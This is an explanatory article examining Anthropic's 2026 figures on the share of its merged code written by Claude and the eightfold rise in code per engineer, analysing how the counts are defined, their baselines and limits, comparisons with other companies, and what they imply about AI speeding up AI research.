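# Anthropic's June 2026 figures on how much of its code Claude writes

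## What Anthropic published in June 2026

Anthropic develops Claude, a family of AI models that can hold a conversation, write programs and carry out long tasks on a computer. On 4 June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, a research unit inside the company, published an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on how much of the work of building Claude was being done by Claude itself. The essay uses public test results and previously unreleased internal data.

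According to Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 Claude was writing "more than 80% of the code we merge into Anthropic's codebase". Anthropic also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day between April and June 2026 as in 2024. (The essay's opening paragraphs use 2021–2025 as the baseline instead, but the fuller statement later in the text uses 2024.) A codebase is the shared source code from which a company builds its software, and to merge a change is to accept it into the codebase, usually after tests and review. Both figures are therefore based on lines of code accepted at one company.

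### The Institute and the share offering

The Institute was about three months old. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches an institute to tackle AI risks* (2026) reported its formation on 11 March. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads it and took the new title of Head of Public Benefit. According to Anthropic's announcement, the Institute merged three existing teams: the Frontier Red Team, which stress-tests models to find the limits of what they can do, and two groups that study how people use AI and how it affects jobs and the economy. The argument for housing the Institute inside the company was that only the builders of the most advanced models can see how their development is going.

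On 7 May, some weeks before the essay, Anthropic (2026) published *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, a research agenda with a section on AI R&D, the engineering and research that produce new AI models. In it, the Institute promised more detailed information on how far AI tools had sped up the company's own work, and listed how to measure the overall speed of AI R&D as an open question. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published the same day, Clark put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. On the day the June essay appeared, he said in an interview for Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that he wanted the essay to give people "a sense of what's coming" and to introduce lawmakers to the subject before they began hearing about it from all sides. He thought the main news was that AI progress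 would speed up in the coming years, contrary to some popular opinion.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares. On 1 June, three days before the essay, Anthropic (2026) announced in *Anthropic confidentially submits draft S-1 to the SEC* that it had sent the US securities regulator a draft of its S-1, the document a US company files before offering shares to the public. It had not yet set a price or a number of shares. Beatrice Nolan (2026), covering the essay for Fortune a day after it came out, put the company's value at almost $1 trillion. Anthropic filed the public version on 26 October, as it announced in *Anthropic files S-1 with the SEC for proposed initial public offering* (2026), and trading began on 19 November, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

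The timing matters because Anthropic sells the coding tools that its engineers use, so a figure for how much those engineers get out of them is also an advertisement. The promise to publish such data predates the filing notice, but a company works on a share offering for months before filing, so the order of the dates is weak evidence of whether the offering played a part. This is a reason to read the definitions closely, though not to doubt the counts, because a company with several true numbers can pick the most flattering one. In one respect Anthropic did not do that. Its leaders had said in public that Claude wrote 90% or more of the code, and Favaro and Clark used a stricter count that gave a lower figure.

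### How a change gets into the codebase

Suppose an engineer has to fix a broken export button in a program. The engineer creates a branch, a separate copy of the code where mistakes don't affect the main version, and edits the faulty lines there. The engineer then opens a pull request, a formal proposal to merge the edits into the main version. GitHub's guide *About pull requests* describes the checks and reviews that follow. Automated checks build the program with the change, run the tests and scan the code for known kinds of fault. Colleagues read the changed lines, comment on them and may ask for revisions. Once the required checks and reviews are complete, someone merges the change. It then goes from the main version to production, the software that customers and the company's own systems run.

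Anthropic counts code when it is merged, so neither figure includes abandoned drafts or the time spent diagnosing bugs and deciding what to build. The size of a change also may not reflect the work involved, since a two-line fix may take a day and a two-thousand-line change may be routine.

Claude also reviews code. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) described a system that sends a team of AI agents to look for bugs in nearly every pull request at the company. The agents can comment but cannot approve changes, which was "still a human call". By the spring of 2026, Claude could be both the author and the most thorough reviewer of a change to Anthropic's codebase, while a person decided whether to accept it.

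### From pasted snippets to agents

Favaro and Clark write that in Anthropic's first years, its staff worked as people at any technology company did, typing code and documents on laptops. From 2023 they could ask a chatbot for short pieces of code. The chatbot could not open the project or run the code it wrote, so the engineer copied the code into an editor, tried it, and copied any error message back into the chat.

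A coding agent reads, writes and runs code itself, so the engineer doesn't have to copy code to and from a chatbot. Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a research preview on 24 February 2025. The programmer Simon Willison described it on his blog as a command-line tool, meaning that the user works with it by typing into a terminal. Anthropic's guide *How Claude Code works* describes a loop in which the model gathers context, acts, and checks the result. When an engineer asks it to repair failing tests, for example, it may run the tests to see which fail, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them, and run the tests again. It uses each result in the next step and continues until the task is done or the engineer interrupts. Claude Code uses much the same kind of model as a chatbot, but it is an agent because it also has tools for opening files, running commands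 and searching the web. Without them, Claude could reply only with text.

How long an agent can work unattended depends partly on how often it has to stop and ask for permission, which Claude Code lets users choose. In manual mode it asks before every file edit and command, while in automatic mode a separate classifier screens its actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. Claude Code can also start other agents, each with its own working memory, and collect their summaries when they finish. Favaro and Clark write that agents began to run for hours, and to hand hours of work to other agents, in 2026. Early that year Anthropic's staff were using a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, internally, and several of the results in the essay come from work with it.

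Anthropic's introduction to agentic coding contrasts the old cycle of writing, testing, reading errors and fixing with a new one, in which a person defines a goal, reviews the proposed changes and approves them. Usage data fit that description fairly well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction. Calling Claude the "author" of a line in 2026 therefore means that Claude produced the text, in most cases as part of something a person had asked for.

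### Why line counts bear on self-improving AI

Favaro and Clark care about code because of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own more capable successor without human involvement. They say this has not happened yet and "is not inevitable", but they think it could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

Other writers use "recursive self-improvement" more loosely. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord traces the idea to I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which a machine designs a better machine, which then designs a better one. Ord applies the phrase to the whole range of cases, including those where humans still do almost all of the work. Axios used it in May for AI that merely helps to speed up AI research. Anthropic was already in the middle of recursive self-improvement in June 2026 by Ord's definition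 but not by its own, although nobody disagreed about the facts. The narrow sense is the better one to use when reading the June figures, because it sets the harder test.

To connect the code figures with that test, Favaro and Clark divide the work of building a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) into engineering and research. Engineering covers writing the code, setting up the infrastructure and overseeing training. Research covers deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. For both, they use a scale of responsibility based on ordinary careers. A new employee gets a specified task, such as fixing the broken export button. A more experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and has to devise the method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next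 quarter.

Favaro and Clark place Claude at slightly different points on this scale for engineering and research. In engineering, they say it can take a vaguely specified problem and find its own method. In research, they say it can match or beat skilled people at running an experiment that someone else has specified well. They consider it much weaker at choosing goals in both areas, and they see this weakness as the gap between present systems and a self-improving one. The 80% and eightfold figures are about engineering and mostly describe execution. For research, the essay relies on separate evidence from experiments and work sessions.

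Favaro and Clark argue that AI could speed up its own improvement by taking over the execution of research. They rely on evidence from inside Anthropic because public benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do, don't measure whether the model speeds up the company that made it. They report that Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code and does much of the work of running experiments. Great new ideas in AI arrive years apart, they say, and progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. They cite Edison's line that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and claim that machines are taking over the perspiration. If so, even a Claude that never learned to pick good problems would make AI development faster and faster, since each person could steer far more work than before. They also suspect that models could eventually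 acquire "research taste", the sense of which problems matter and which results to trust, as they have acquired other skills they once lacked.

Much of this depends on progress coming mostly from hard work. Favaro and Clark raise the objection that choosing the problems may matter most, and they grant that it is unclear whether present training methods could produce that ability. Counting lines of code cannot settle the question, because the count is the same whether the idea behind the code was brilliant or poor. Of the three futures they sketch, they think it unlikely that progress will stall, and they read their evidence as pointing to a middle course in which AI does much of the development while people set the directions and judge the results. In the third, full recursive self-improvement, the pace of progress would depend on the supply of computing power and on how efficiently AI systems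 learned to use it.

In the essay, Favaro and Clark say they want the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development, so that society and research on keeping AI under control can catch up. Several leading labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would need a way to verify that the others had stopped. Anthropic expects it would slow down or pause if that means of verification existed and the other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It announced no pause of its own, arguing that one lab stopping alone would mostly change who was in the lead.

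### From lines of code to the pace of AI

Getting from two line counts to a conclusion about AI building AI takes several inferences, and a reader has to check them in order. The first question is what Anthropic counted, and on what grounds it credited a line to Claude or to an engineer's day. The second is whether the code is good, because eight times as much code would be a burden on the company if it broke or nobody could maintain it. If the quality holds up, the third is how much faster the staff work, since engineers do much besides write code.

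The code figures don't measure how much of the research Claude has taken over. As Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, wrote in a July note on the figures, "8× more code doesn't mean 8× more research". In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies track a more direct measure, the share of AI R&D done by AI. Claims about self-improvement depend on how much faster AI advances when the people who build it work this way. Faster staff can think up and code more experiments, but each experiment still needs computing power and time to run.

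## What the 80% share counts

The 80% figure is the number of lines Anthropic attributes to Claude divided by the number of lines merged to production over the same period. Anthropic gives this definition in a footnote to the June essay, while the main text refers more loosely to code merged into the codebase. Both counts cover only new work, so the figure describes what Anthropic's staff were adding in May 2026. It doesn't show how much of the whole codebase Claude wrote, since that includes code from the years before Claude contributed much. The figure also counts rewriting as new work. If Claude wrote 100 lines on Monday and 100 better ones to replace them on Tuesday, and an engineer merged both versions, Claude would get credit for 200 lines.

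To get the numerator, Anthropic has to identify which merged lines came from Claude. The essay doesn't describe the internal system that does this, but Anthropic offers its customers a tool for the same job. According to its documentation, the tool compares the lines that a pull request adds with what Claude produced in Claude Code sessions that edited the same files between 21 days before the merge and two days after it. It first trims spaces, standardizes quotation marks and converts the text to lowercase, so a line still counts as Claude's if an engineer only tidies its layout.

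A method like this would miss some of Claude's work. Lines that an engineer rewrote heavily might no longer match, and code that waited more than three weeks to be merged could fall outside the time window. Code that an engineer pasted in from an ordinary chat would have no Claude Code session to match. Anthropic may use a different method internally, but it acknowledges in the footnote that its "attribution pipeline has gaps".

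### Why Anthropic's leaders give a higher number

Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, put Claude's share at "90%-plus" on a podcast, as TechSpot reported, and other leaders have given similar figures. According to the footnote, the leaders' estimate includes scripts and experimental code. A script here is a short program that someone writes for a single job, such as plotting test results, and may never use again. Claude can produce scripts very easily and nobody has to merge them, so including them raises Claude's share.

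The footnote gives two more reasons why the 80% figure is on the low side. Attribution has gaps, and the lines not attributed to Claude include files that no person wrote either. For example, when a programmer adds an outside component to a project, a program writes a "lock file" that lists the exact version of every component in use, which can run to thousands of lines. These lines count toward the total and lower Claude's share. The customer tool leaves such files out, so it would probably show a share higher than 80% for the same month's work.

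In an invented example, engineers merge 1,000 lines and the pipeline attributes 810 of them to Claude. Of the other 190, a program generated 60, Claude wrote 50 that the pipeline missed, and people typed 80. Claude's share by Anthropic's definition is 81%. If we drop the generated lines and credit Claude with the missed ones, its share is 860 out of 940, or 91%. The company's two figures could therefore both be right even without the scripts. It would also be a mistake to treat the other 20% as the human share, since people typed only 8% of the lines in this example.

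The stricter count, 80%, is the more solid of the two because someone accepted every line in it. But it excludes unmerged experimental code, which is a drawback for anyone asking how far AI is building AI. Much AI research consists of running experiments, and their code may never reach production, so the 80% figure probably omits some of the code closest to research.

### What "authored" leaves open

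The 80% share doesn't show who chose the task behind a line, who decided how to approach it or who checked the result. Favaro and Clark describe the engineer's part as "directing and reviewing". A line counts the same whether the engineer wrote two pages of exact instructions or one vague sentence, and whether the reviewer studied it or glanced at it.

Anthropic has since separately measured how much work Claude leads. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude led about a quarter of the work of building its next AI models, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. That share is far below any figure Anthropic has given for code in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also distinguished writing code from doing an engineer's job. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of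 Its Code*, he argued that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many software engineers, possibly more, because each can get more done.

Claude's share could have risen to 80% without people writing any less code themselves, because Claude added so much on top. Output per engineer rose eightfold, so for every 100 lines an engineer merged in 2024, an engineer merged about 800 in the second quarter of 2026. If Claude wrote just over 80% of those, up to 160 lines remain, which is more than the original 100. Some of the 160 will be lock files and lines that the pipeline missed, and people may well be typing much less than they used to.

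Claude writes some code that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa gives examples from METR, where staff have used AI to build a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another and a web page for following long agent runs. Such code, which Kwa calls "barely useful", raises the AI's share of the lines without replacing any work that people did before.

### One day's work counted four ways

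Measuring the share in lines of code also affects the result. For example, an engineer might spend an eight-hour day on five tasks and give two of them to Claude.

| Task | Who wrote the code | Lines merged | Changes merged | Engineer's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a new report page | Claude | 500, plus 50 in a lock file | 1 | 1 |
| Rename a setting in four programs | Claude | 350 | 4 | 0.5 |
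| Find and fix a rare crash | Engineer | 10 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Add a new payment rule | Engineer | 90 | 1 | 2 |
| Plan next week's work | No code | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Claude wrote 850 of the 1,000 merged lines (85%) and five of the seven changes (71%), and it handled two of the five tasks (40%). The engineer spent an hour and a half on Claude's two tasks, or 19% of the day. All four percentages are correct, and a company could publish any of them as the share of its work that AI does.

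Now suppose the engineer finds the cause of the crash and then asks Claude to write the ten-line fix. Claude's share of the lines rises by one point, to 86%. Its share of the tasks rises from 40% to 60%, and the tasks that include its code now take up 63% of the engineer's day, although the engineer still did the hard part. Small, difficult changes add few lines, so Claude's share of the lines barely depends on who handles them. A company could report about 85% whether Claude did only the bulky routine work or also fixed the worst bugs.

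In at least one case at Anthropic, the count depends heavily on whether the unit is a fix or a task. Favaro and Clark write that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a single class of errors, with one engineer overseeing it, which was arguably all one task.

The number of lines also depends on how wordy the code is. In a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025, software developers could use AI on some of their tasks and not on others. Kwa looked at the ten developers who had tasks of both kinds and found that they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate, which he calls "sketchy", is 1.83. If Claude needed 1.83 lines to do what a person does in one, and people had written all the remaining code, then 80% of the lines would amount to about 69% of what the code does. The trial used much older models and too few developers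 to settle the size of the effect, but adjusting for wordiness would lower Claude's share, while the two corrections in Anthropic's footnote would raise it. So the share may still overstate how much of the work Claude does, even though Anthropic is right that its attribution is conservative.

### From low single digits to over 90%

Before Claude Code came out in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits. Favaro and Clark use the same measure for this figure as for the 80% figure, so it is the best available baseline. It may be slightly too low, because a system that relies on records of agent sessions would have missed code pasted from a chatbot.

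In March 2025, Amodei predicted in an interview that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. Programmers, he said, would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. He didn't say whose code he meant or how to count it. If he meant the whole software industry, he was wrong, as Palazzolo and Drew concluded about six months later in *Why Anthropic's Coding Prediction Hasn't Panned Out*.

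A more charitable reading is that Amodei was talking about Anthropic. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" there. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, Amodei said this was true on many teams but "not uniformly". That month, the AI safety research group Redwood Research examined the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, using Amodei's public statements, private conversations with Anthropic employees and other sources. Redwood estimated that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams and something like 50% across the company. It thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if one counted all code of any use, including scripts run only once.

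Redwood Research concluded that the prediction had failed, and thought that, on a reasonable definition, reaching 90% would take 9 to 15 months from March 2025. The later figures fit that fairly well. Fourteen months after the prediction, Anthropic reported more than 80% by its strict count, and the share may have been around 90% without the generated files and attribution gaps. Amodei was therefore wrong about the date, even for his own company, but only by months. Redwood also criticized him for not clearly correcting the claim, and asked Anthropic to publish its figure in a more formal document that stated precisely what the share included. The June footnote partly met that request.

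Redwood's estimates also show that the gap between the strict and broad counts predates the June essay. The gap was wider in 2025, when Claude was writing many of the throwaway scripts but only about half of the code that engineers merged. By May 2026, Claude's share of merged code had caught up. Merged code has to pass tests and review, so this change is more informative than a rise in the number of scripts would have been. However, Redwood warned that staff may use Claude as much as they can to learn how to work with it or to test the company's product, which would raise Claude's share of the code more than it raised their output.

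In January 2026, people at Anthropic gave different figures for the share of its code that Claude wrote. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who said he had not written any code by hand for more than two months. He said he had shipped 22 pull requests one day and 27 the day before, all written entirely by Claude, and he put the share for the rest of the company at "pretty much 100%". A company spokesperson told Nolan that the company-wide share was between 70% and 90%, and that the share for Claude Code's own code was about 90%.

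The spokesperson's range matches the one in Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, which announced the customer tool and put the share of code "being written with Claude Code assistance" at 70–90% "across teams". Assistance is a looser standard than authorship, since it could cover a line that an engineer and Claude worked out together. "Across teams" also suggests that the range may describe the spread between teams, in which case it is weak evidence of the company's average. The midpoint, 80%, therefore doesn't show that nothing changed between January and May.

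The next figure came from the S-1 that Anthropic filed in October. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 90% of code contributions in September 2026. Montoro pointed out that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. It also doesn't state how much of Claude's code reached production without human edits. The amended prospectus of early November repeated the 90% figure, according to *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (Europa Press, 2026).

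If the S-1 uses the June definition, Claude's share of the code rose from over 80% to over 90% in four months. If it uses the leaders' broader definition, the September figure may show no change, because they were already saying 90% or more before June. The S-1's other coding figure, on output per engineer, refers to code contributed to the codebase, so the narrower June definition is somewhat more likely.

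| Period | Claude's share | What the figure counts | Comparable with May 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Low single digits | Lines merged to production | Yes |
| October 2025 | About 50% | Merged lines, as estimated by Redwood Research | Roughly |
| January 2026 | 70–90% | Code written with Claude Code's assistance | Only loosely |
| May 2026 | Over 80% | Lines merged to production | – |
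| Leaders' estimate, before June 2026 | 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experiments | No |
| September 2026 | Over 90% | "Contributions", with no definition | Only if the definition is the same |

The three figures for merged lines rise from almost nothing to about half and then to more than 80% in roughly fifteen months. Uncertainty about definitions could change any of them by several points, and Redwood's by more, but it could not explain a rise that large.

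### Shares at other companies

Google, Microsoft and Snap have also publicized how much of their code AI generates, as TechSpot noted in its report on Rao, but their numbers are hard to compare with Anthropic's. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of the company's code, according to Nolan, and Salesforce gave a similar figure. Nadella's figure is more than a year older than Anthropic's May 2026 count, so it can't show how far apart the companies are now. It was higher than Anthropic's share in February 2025. Either Microsoft's engineers were relying on AI more heavily than Anthropic's, or the two companies were counting different things.

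The word "generating" allows for the second possibility, because generated code is often not merged. Swarmia's *Claude Code activity breakdown*, a guide from a company that sells software for measuring engineering work, warns that an engineer could accept 200 lines from Claude Code while making a ten-line pull request. A company would credit the AI with 200 lines if it counted accepted lines, but with ten at most if it counted merged lines.

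Nolan quotes an OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name Roon, as saying that AI writes 100% of his code. Cherny made a similar statement about his own work at Anthropic. Neither is a company average, and Anthropic's spokesperson gave a lower figure than Cherny did.

According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, has said that AI tools wrote 95% or more of the code at about a quarter of the startups in its winter 2025 group. A new company has no old code, so AI's share of its recent code is nearly the same as AI's share of all its code, which is not true of Anthropic or Microsoft. Nolan also cites a January 2026 study in *Science* that used another unit, the function, which is a named block of code within a program. The study examined Python functions on GitHub and attributed about 29% of those from the United States to AI,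 with lower shares in other countries.

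## What the eightfold rise counts

The eightfold figure compares the number of lines of code Anthropic's staff merged per engineer per day in a quarter with the same number for 2024. Anthropic published only the ratios, so outsiders don't know whether its engineers started from 50 lines a day or 500.

The count includes all the code an engineer merges, whether the engineer or Claude wrote it. If an engineer merges 700 lines from Claude and 100 typed by hand, the engineer's output is 800 lines. The figure therefore measures the combined output of engineers and Claude.

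### The quarterly series

The June essay includes a bar chart of code output per engineer for each quarter since the spring of 2021. The table lists the values, with the 2024 level set to 1.

| Quarter | Lines per engineer per day (2024 = 1) | Rise on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2021 to Q4 2024 | About 1 | – |
| Q1 2025 | 1.2 | 20% |
| Q2 2025 | 1.5 | 25% |
| Q3 2025 | 1.9 | 27% |
| Q4 2025 | 2.5 | 32% |
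| Q1 2026 | 5.8 | 132% |
| Q2 2026 (part) | 8 | 38% |

The last value covers only part of a quarter, because the essay came out on 4 June. Kwa assumes it covers roughly the first half of the quarter, and calculates that if the exponential trend continued, output would have passed ten times the baseline by the end of June.

Favaro and Clark point out two bends in the series. The first came in 2025, when Claude began to run code instead of suggesting it for an engineer to copy and paste. The second came in 2026, when models began to work on their own for longer.

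Both explanations are plausible. A faster chatbot saved little time while the engineer still had to copy the code, and an agent removes that step. But an engineer can't supervise many agents at once if each needs help every few minutes. When agents can work for hours, the engineer can start several and come back to finished changes. The limits are then how many agents one person can direct and how much of their code people can review.

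The flat stretch before 2025 is good evidence for the first explanation. Anthropic's staff had chatbots from 2023, and the chart marks three generations of Claude before the line rises, so better snippets alone did not lead engineers to merge more code.

The second bend is much sharper. Output rose by 7 times the 2024 level in all, and 5.5 of that came in the first months of 2026. The biggest jump, from 2.5 to 5.8, happened in the quarter when staff were using Mythos Preview internally. But the chart can't separate the effect of a better model from other changes in the same months. Staff were learning to run several agents at once, and automated review, which Anthropic described in March, may have sped up merging.

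### Which years the baseline covers

The essay's two baselines, "2021-2025" in the introduction and 2024 in the main text, give different answers because output was already rising in 2025.

The chart has 19 quarters up to the end of 2025. Fifteen of them are at about 1, and the four quarters of 2025 add up to 7.1. If each quarter has equal weight, the baseline is the average of 22.1 divided by 19, or 1.16. A level of 8 is about 6.9 times that. An average over engineers would give more weight to the later years, when Anthropic had more of them. If the number of engineers had doubled every year, for example, the baseline would be 1.4, and a level of 8 would be only 5.7 times that.

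The introduction's "2021-2025" is probably loose wording for the years up to the start of 2025. Kwa reads the baseline as 2021–2024, which gives the same result as 2024 alone because output was flat over those years. The main text's version is the one to use.

A 2024 baseline is useful for comparing work before and after coding agents, but a later one better shows how fast things were changing in 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, engineers merged about 4.5 times as much code as the 2025 average, and 3.2 times as much as in the last quarter of 2025.

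### The average engineer and the typical one

The two passages also differ on whose output rose. In the introduction, engineers ship eight times as much code "on average", while in the main text "the typical engineer" merges eight times as much. An average can rise much more than the typical person's output does.

Suppose ten engineers each merged 100 lines a day in 2024. Two years later, nine of them merge 300 lines and the tenth, who runs a large group of agents, merges 5,300. Together they merge 8,000 lines, so the average has risen eightfold, but the typical engineer's output has only tripled. Coding agents make such a gap more likely, because one person using them can now produce far more code than a colleague who works without them. Boris Cherny's 27 pull requests in a day are surely not typical, even at Anthropic.

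The chart's wording suggests that the eightfold rise is an average. It shows code per "active contributor", and Kwa quotes Anthropic's definition of that term: "a distinct author in the trailing twelve months". Kwa treats the rise as a mean. Anthropic published nothing about how the lines were spread among its staff, so it is safer to say that output rose eightfold "on average".

The result also depends on who the definition counts, which is anyone who has contributed code in the past year, whatever their job. If ten engineers merge 800 lines a day each and ten salespeople start making an occasional small change, the average falls to just over 400, although no engineer is doing less. Kwa mentions this possibility and the reverse, in which occasional contributors stop coding and the average rises, but he thinks a large fall in the number of contributors is unlikely. Since Claude makes it easier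 for people who can't program to contribute, changes in who counts are more likely to have lowered Anthropic's figure than raised it.

### Why lines are a poor unit

Anthropic concedes that a line count "measures quantity over quality" and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". The number of lines can grow faster than the amount of useful work for several reasons.

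Tests are one thing that can raise the line count faster than the amount of work done. A test is code that runs other code and checks the result. Suppose a new feature takes 20 lines, and in 2024 an engineer would have added two tests of 15 lines each, for a total of 50 lines. Claude can easily write twelve such tests, which brings the total to 200. The feature is the same, though probably safer, and few people would say that four times as much work had been done.

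Claude may also use more lines than a person would for the same function. If the range Kwa found in METR's early-2025 trial applied to all of Anthropic's code in 2026, the eightfold rise would shrink to between 3.1 and 6.6 times. His central estimate gives about 4.4 times.

Kwa has a good argument that wordiness can't explain most of the rise. Switching from human to AI authors inflates the count mainly while the switch is happening. He thinks AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the baseline, and by informal accounts the newer models were not much wordier than earlier ones. So the later climb from 2.5 to 8 must have come mostly from something else. He is less sure what happens when AI gets very fast, because people who no longer have time to read the code may let it bloat.

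Rewrites add lines too, since every merged version counts. Good work can also add very few lines. An engineer who replaces 2,000 tangled lines with 200 clear ones improves the codebase but adds only a tenth as many lines as the original code did.

The hardest part to judge is work that people do only because it now takes little effort. In an earlier Anthropic survey, staff said they would not otherwise have done 27% of the work they did with Claude's help. They also reported spending only slightly less time on each kind of task but producing considerably more.

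Some of this extra work is valuable. According to Favaro and Clark, the 800-odd fixes that Claude shipped in April 2026 cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. Other extra work is less necessary. Kwa describes people at METR redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. He considers it possible that AI speeds up such low-stakes coding more than twentyfold, while the code is worth only 5–20% as much as normal code. If an engineer who used to merge 100 lines of core code now merges 300, plus 500 other lines each worth a tenth as much, the number of lines is eight times as high but their total value is only 3.5 times as high.

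Such code can't be worthless if people use their time sensibly. Kwa reasons that most of his colleagues get less than a 25-fold speedup on it, so an hour with AI replaces at most 25 hours of coding by hand. Anyone who chooses to spend an hour this way must expect it to be at least as valuable as an hour of ordinary coding. The code is then worth at least 4% of what 25 ordinary hours would have produced. But he doubts that people always choose so carefully, partly because coding with AI is often more fun than coding used to be.

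One common complaint about line counts is that people pad their code when managers reward them for volume. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines, and that they produce more code because they use AI to write it. This is a fair answer to the suspicion of padding, but it doesn't address the other problems. Tests, wordy code and nonessential projects all multiply when code becomes easier to write, whether or not anyone is trying to raise the count.

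Counting pull requests instead of lines gives a much smaller rise. gu-log's *Anthropic's Internal Data* (2026), a blog post from February, reports that Anthropic's engineers were merging 67% more pull requests per day with Claude Code. Lines per engineer had risen by 150% by the end of 2025. If the two figures cover about the same period, the average pull request had grown by half, and a good part of the rise in lines came from larger changes rather than more of them. Pull requests are not clearly a better unit than lines, since an engineer can split one change into five, and Anthropic itself called them "an incomplete measure of developer velocity".

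The volume of code is also rising outside Anthropic. In a footnote, Favaro and Clark write that GitHub, the platform where much of the world's software is built, received about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year. That is a total rather than a rate per person, and it includes commits from people who have only just started to program. Still, the world was probably not producing 14 times as much useful software as the year before.

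Despite these faults, the line count is good evidence that something large changed. It stayed level for almost four years while the company grew and its products changed, so ordinary variation doesn't produce swings this large. Even after allowing generously for wordier code, engineers were merging several times as much code as before. How much more work they were getting done is a separate calculation, which also depends on how much of their time they had been spending on coding.

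### The lines Claude didn't write

According to Anthropic's two headline figures, an engineer merges eight lines of code for every line an engineer merged in 2024, and at least 80% of merged lines are credited to Claude. That leaves up to 1.6 of the eight lines (20%) not credited to Claude. Anthropic did not publish the 1.6 figure, which is calculated here from the other two.

This calculation assumes that May was a normal month, because the 80% is for May and the eightfold rise is for the second quarter so far. It also assumes that both figures cover the same code and the same people. The 1.6 is an upper limit, because Anthropic said "more than 80%". If the true share was 85%, the remainder is 1.2 times the 2024 level, and if it was 87.5%, the remainder equals the 2024 level.

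The remainder includes code that people typed, generated files, and lines that the attribution system missed. Generated files probably increase along with the rest of the code, since more projects need more of them.

If generated files made up 10% of merged lines in both years, and the system missed Claude's authorship of another 5% in 2026, then generated files account for 0.8 of the 1.6 and missed lines for 0.4. People typed the remaining 0.4, less than half of the roughly 0.9 they typed in 2024. If the shares were instead 5% and 2%, people typed slightly more than in 2024. Anthropic's two figures are therefore consistent with either a large fall or a slight rise in hand-written code.

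Other evidence suggests that engineers type less code themselves than they did in 2024. Favaro and Clark quote an employee who had written no code for about five months. One employee is weak evidence about the average, but it is hard to see why engineers with a capable agent would be typing more than before.

### From eight times to 45 times

Anthropic gave a far higher figure in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November and quoted in Spanish by Europa Press. In the three months to 30 September 2026, the average daily volume of code contributed to the codebase per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Like the June figures, this number comes from Anthropic alone. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has passed judgment on the accuracy of the prospectus.

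If this is the June measure, output per engineer rose more than fivefold between the spring and the summer. The largest earlier jump, at the start of 2026, was 2.3-fold. Another jump of that size would have raised the figure from 8 to about 19, or to 23 if it had started from the 10 that Kwa projected for the end of June. The reported figure is about twice 23.

The wording mostly points to the same measure. The baseline year and the rate per engineer per day are the same. "Contributed" sounds looser than "merged", but the June chart was also labeled as code contributed per person. The filing specifies code contributed to the codebase, so Anthropic is unlikely to have counted throwaway scripts.

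The word "engineer" could make a bigger difference. In June, Anthropic divided by everyone who had contributed code in the past year. If it now divides only by the people it employs as engineers, but still counts everyone's code, the ratio goes up. Suppose nearly all contributors in 2024 were engineers, and by summer 2026 only half were. The new method would then double the result. A figure of 45 would correspond to about 22 on the June measure, which is close to what another record quarter would have produced.

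A few very heavy users could have a similar effect on the average. If 95 engineers in 100 merged 16 times as much as in 2024 and the other five merged 600 times as much, the average would be about 45 times the 2024 figure. The filing gives an average but no figure for the typical engineer.

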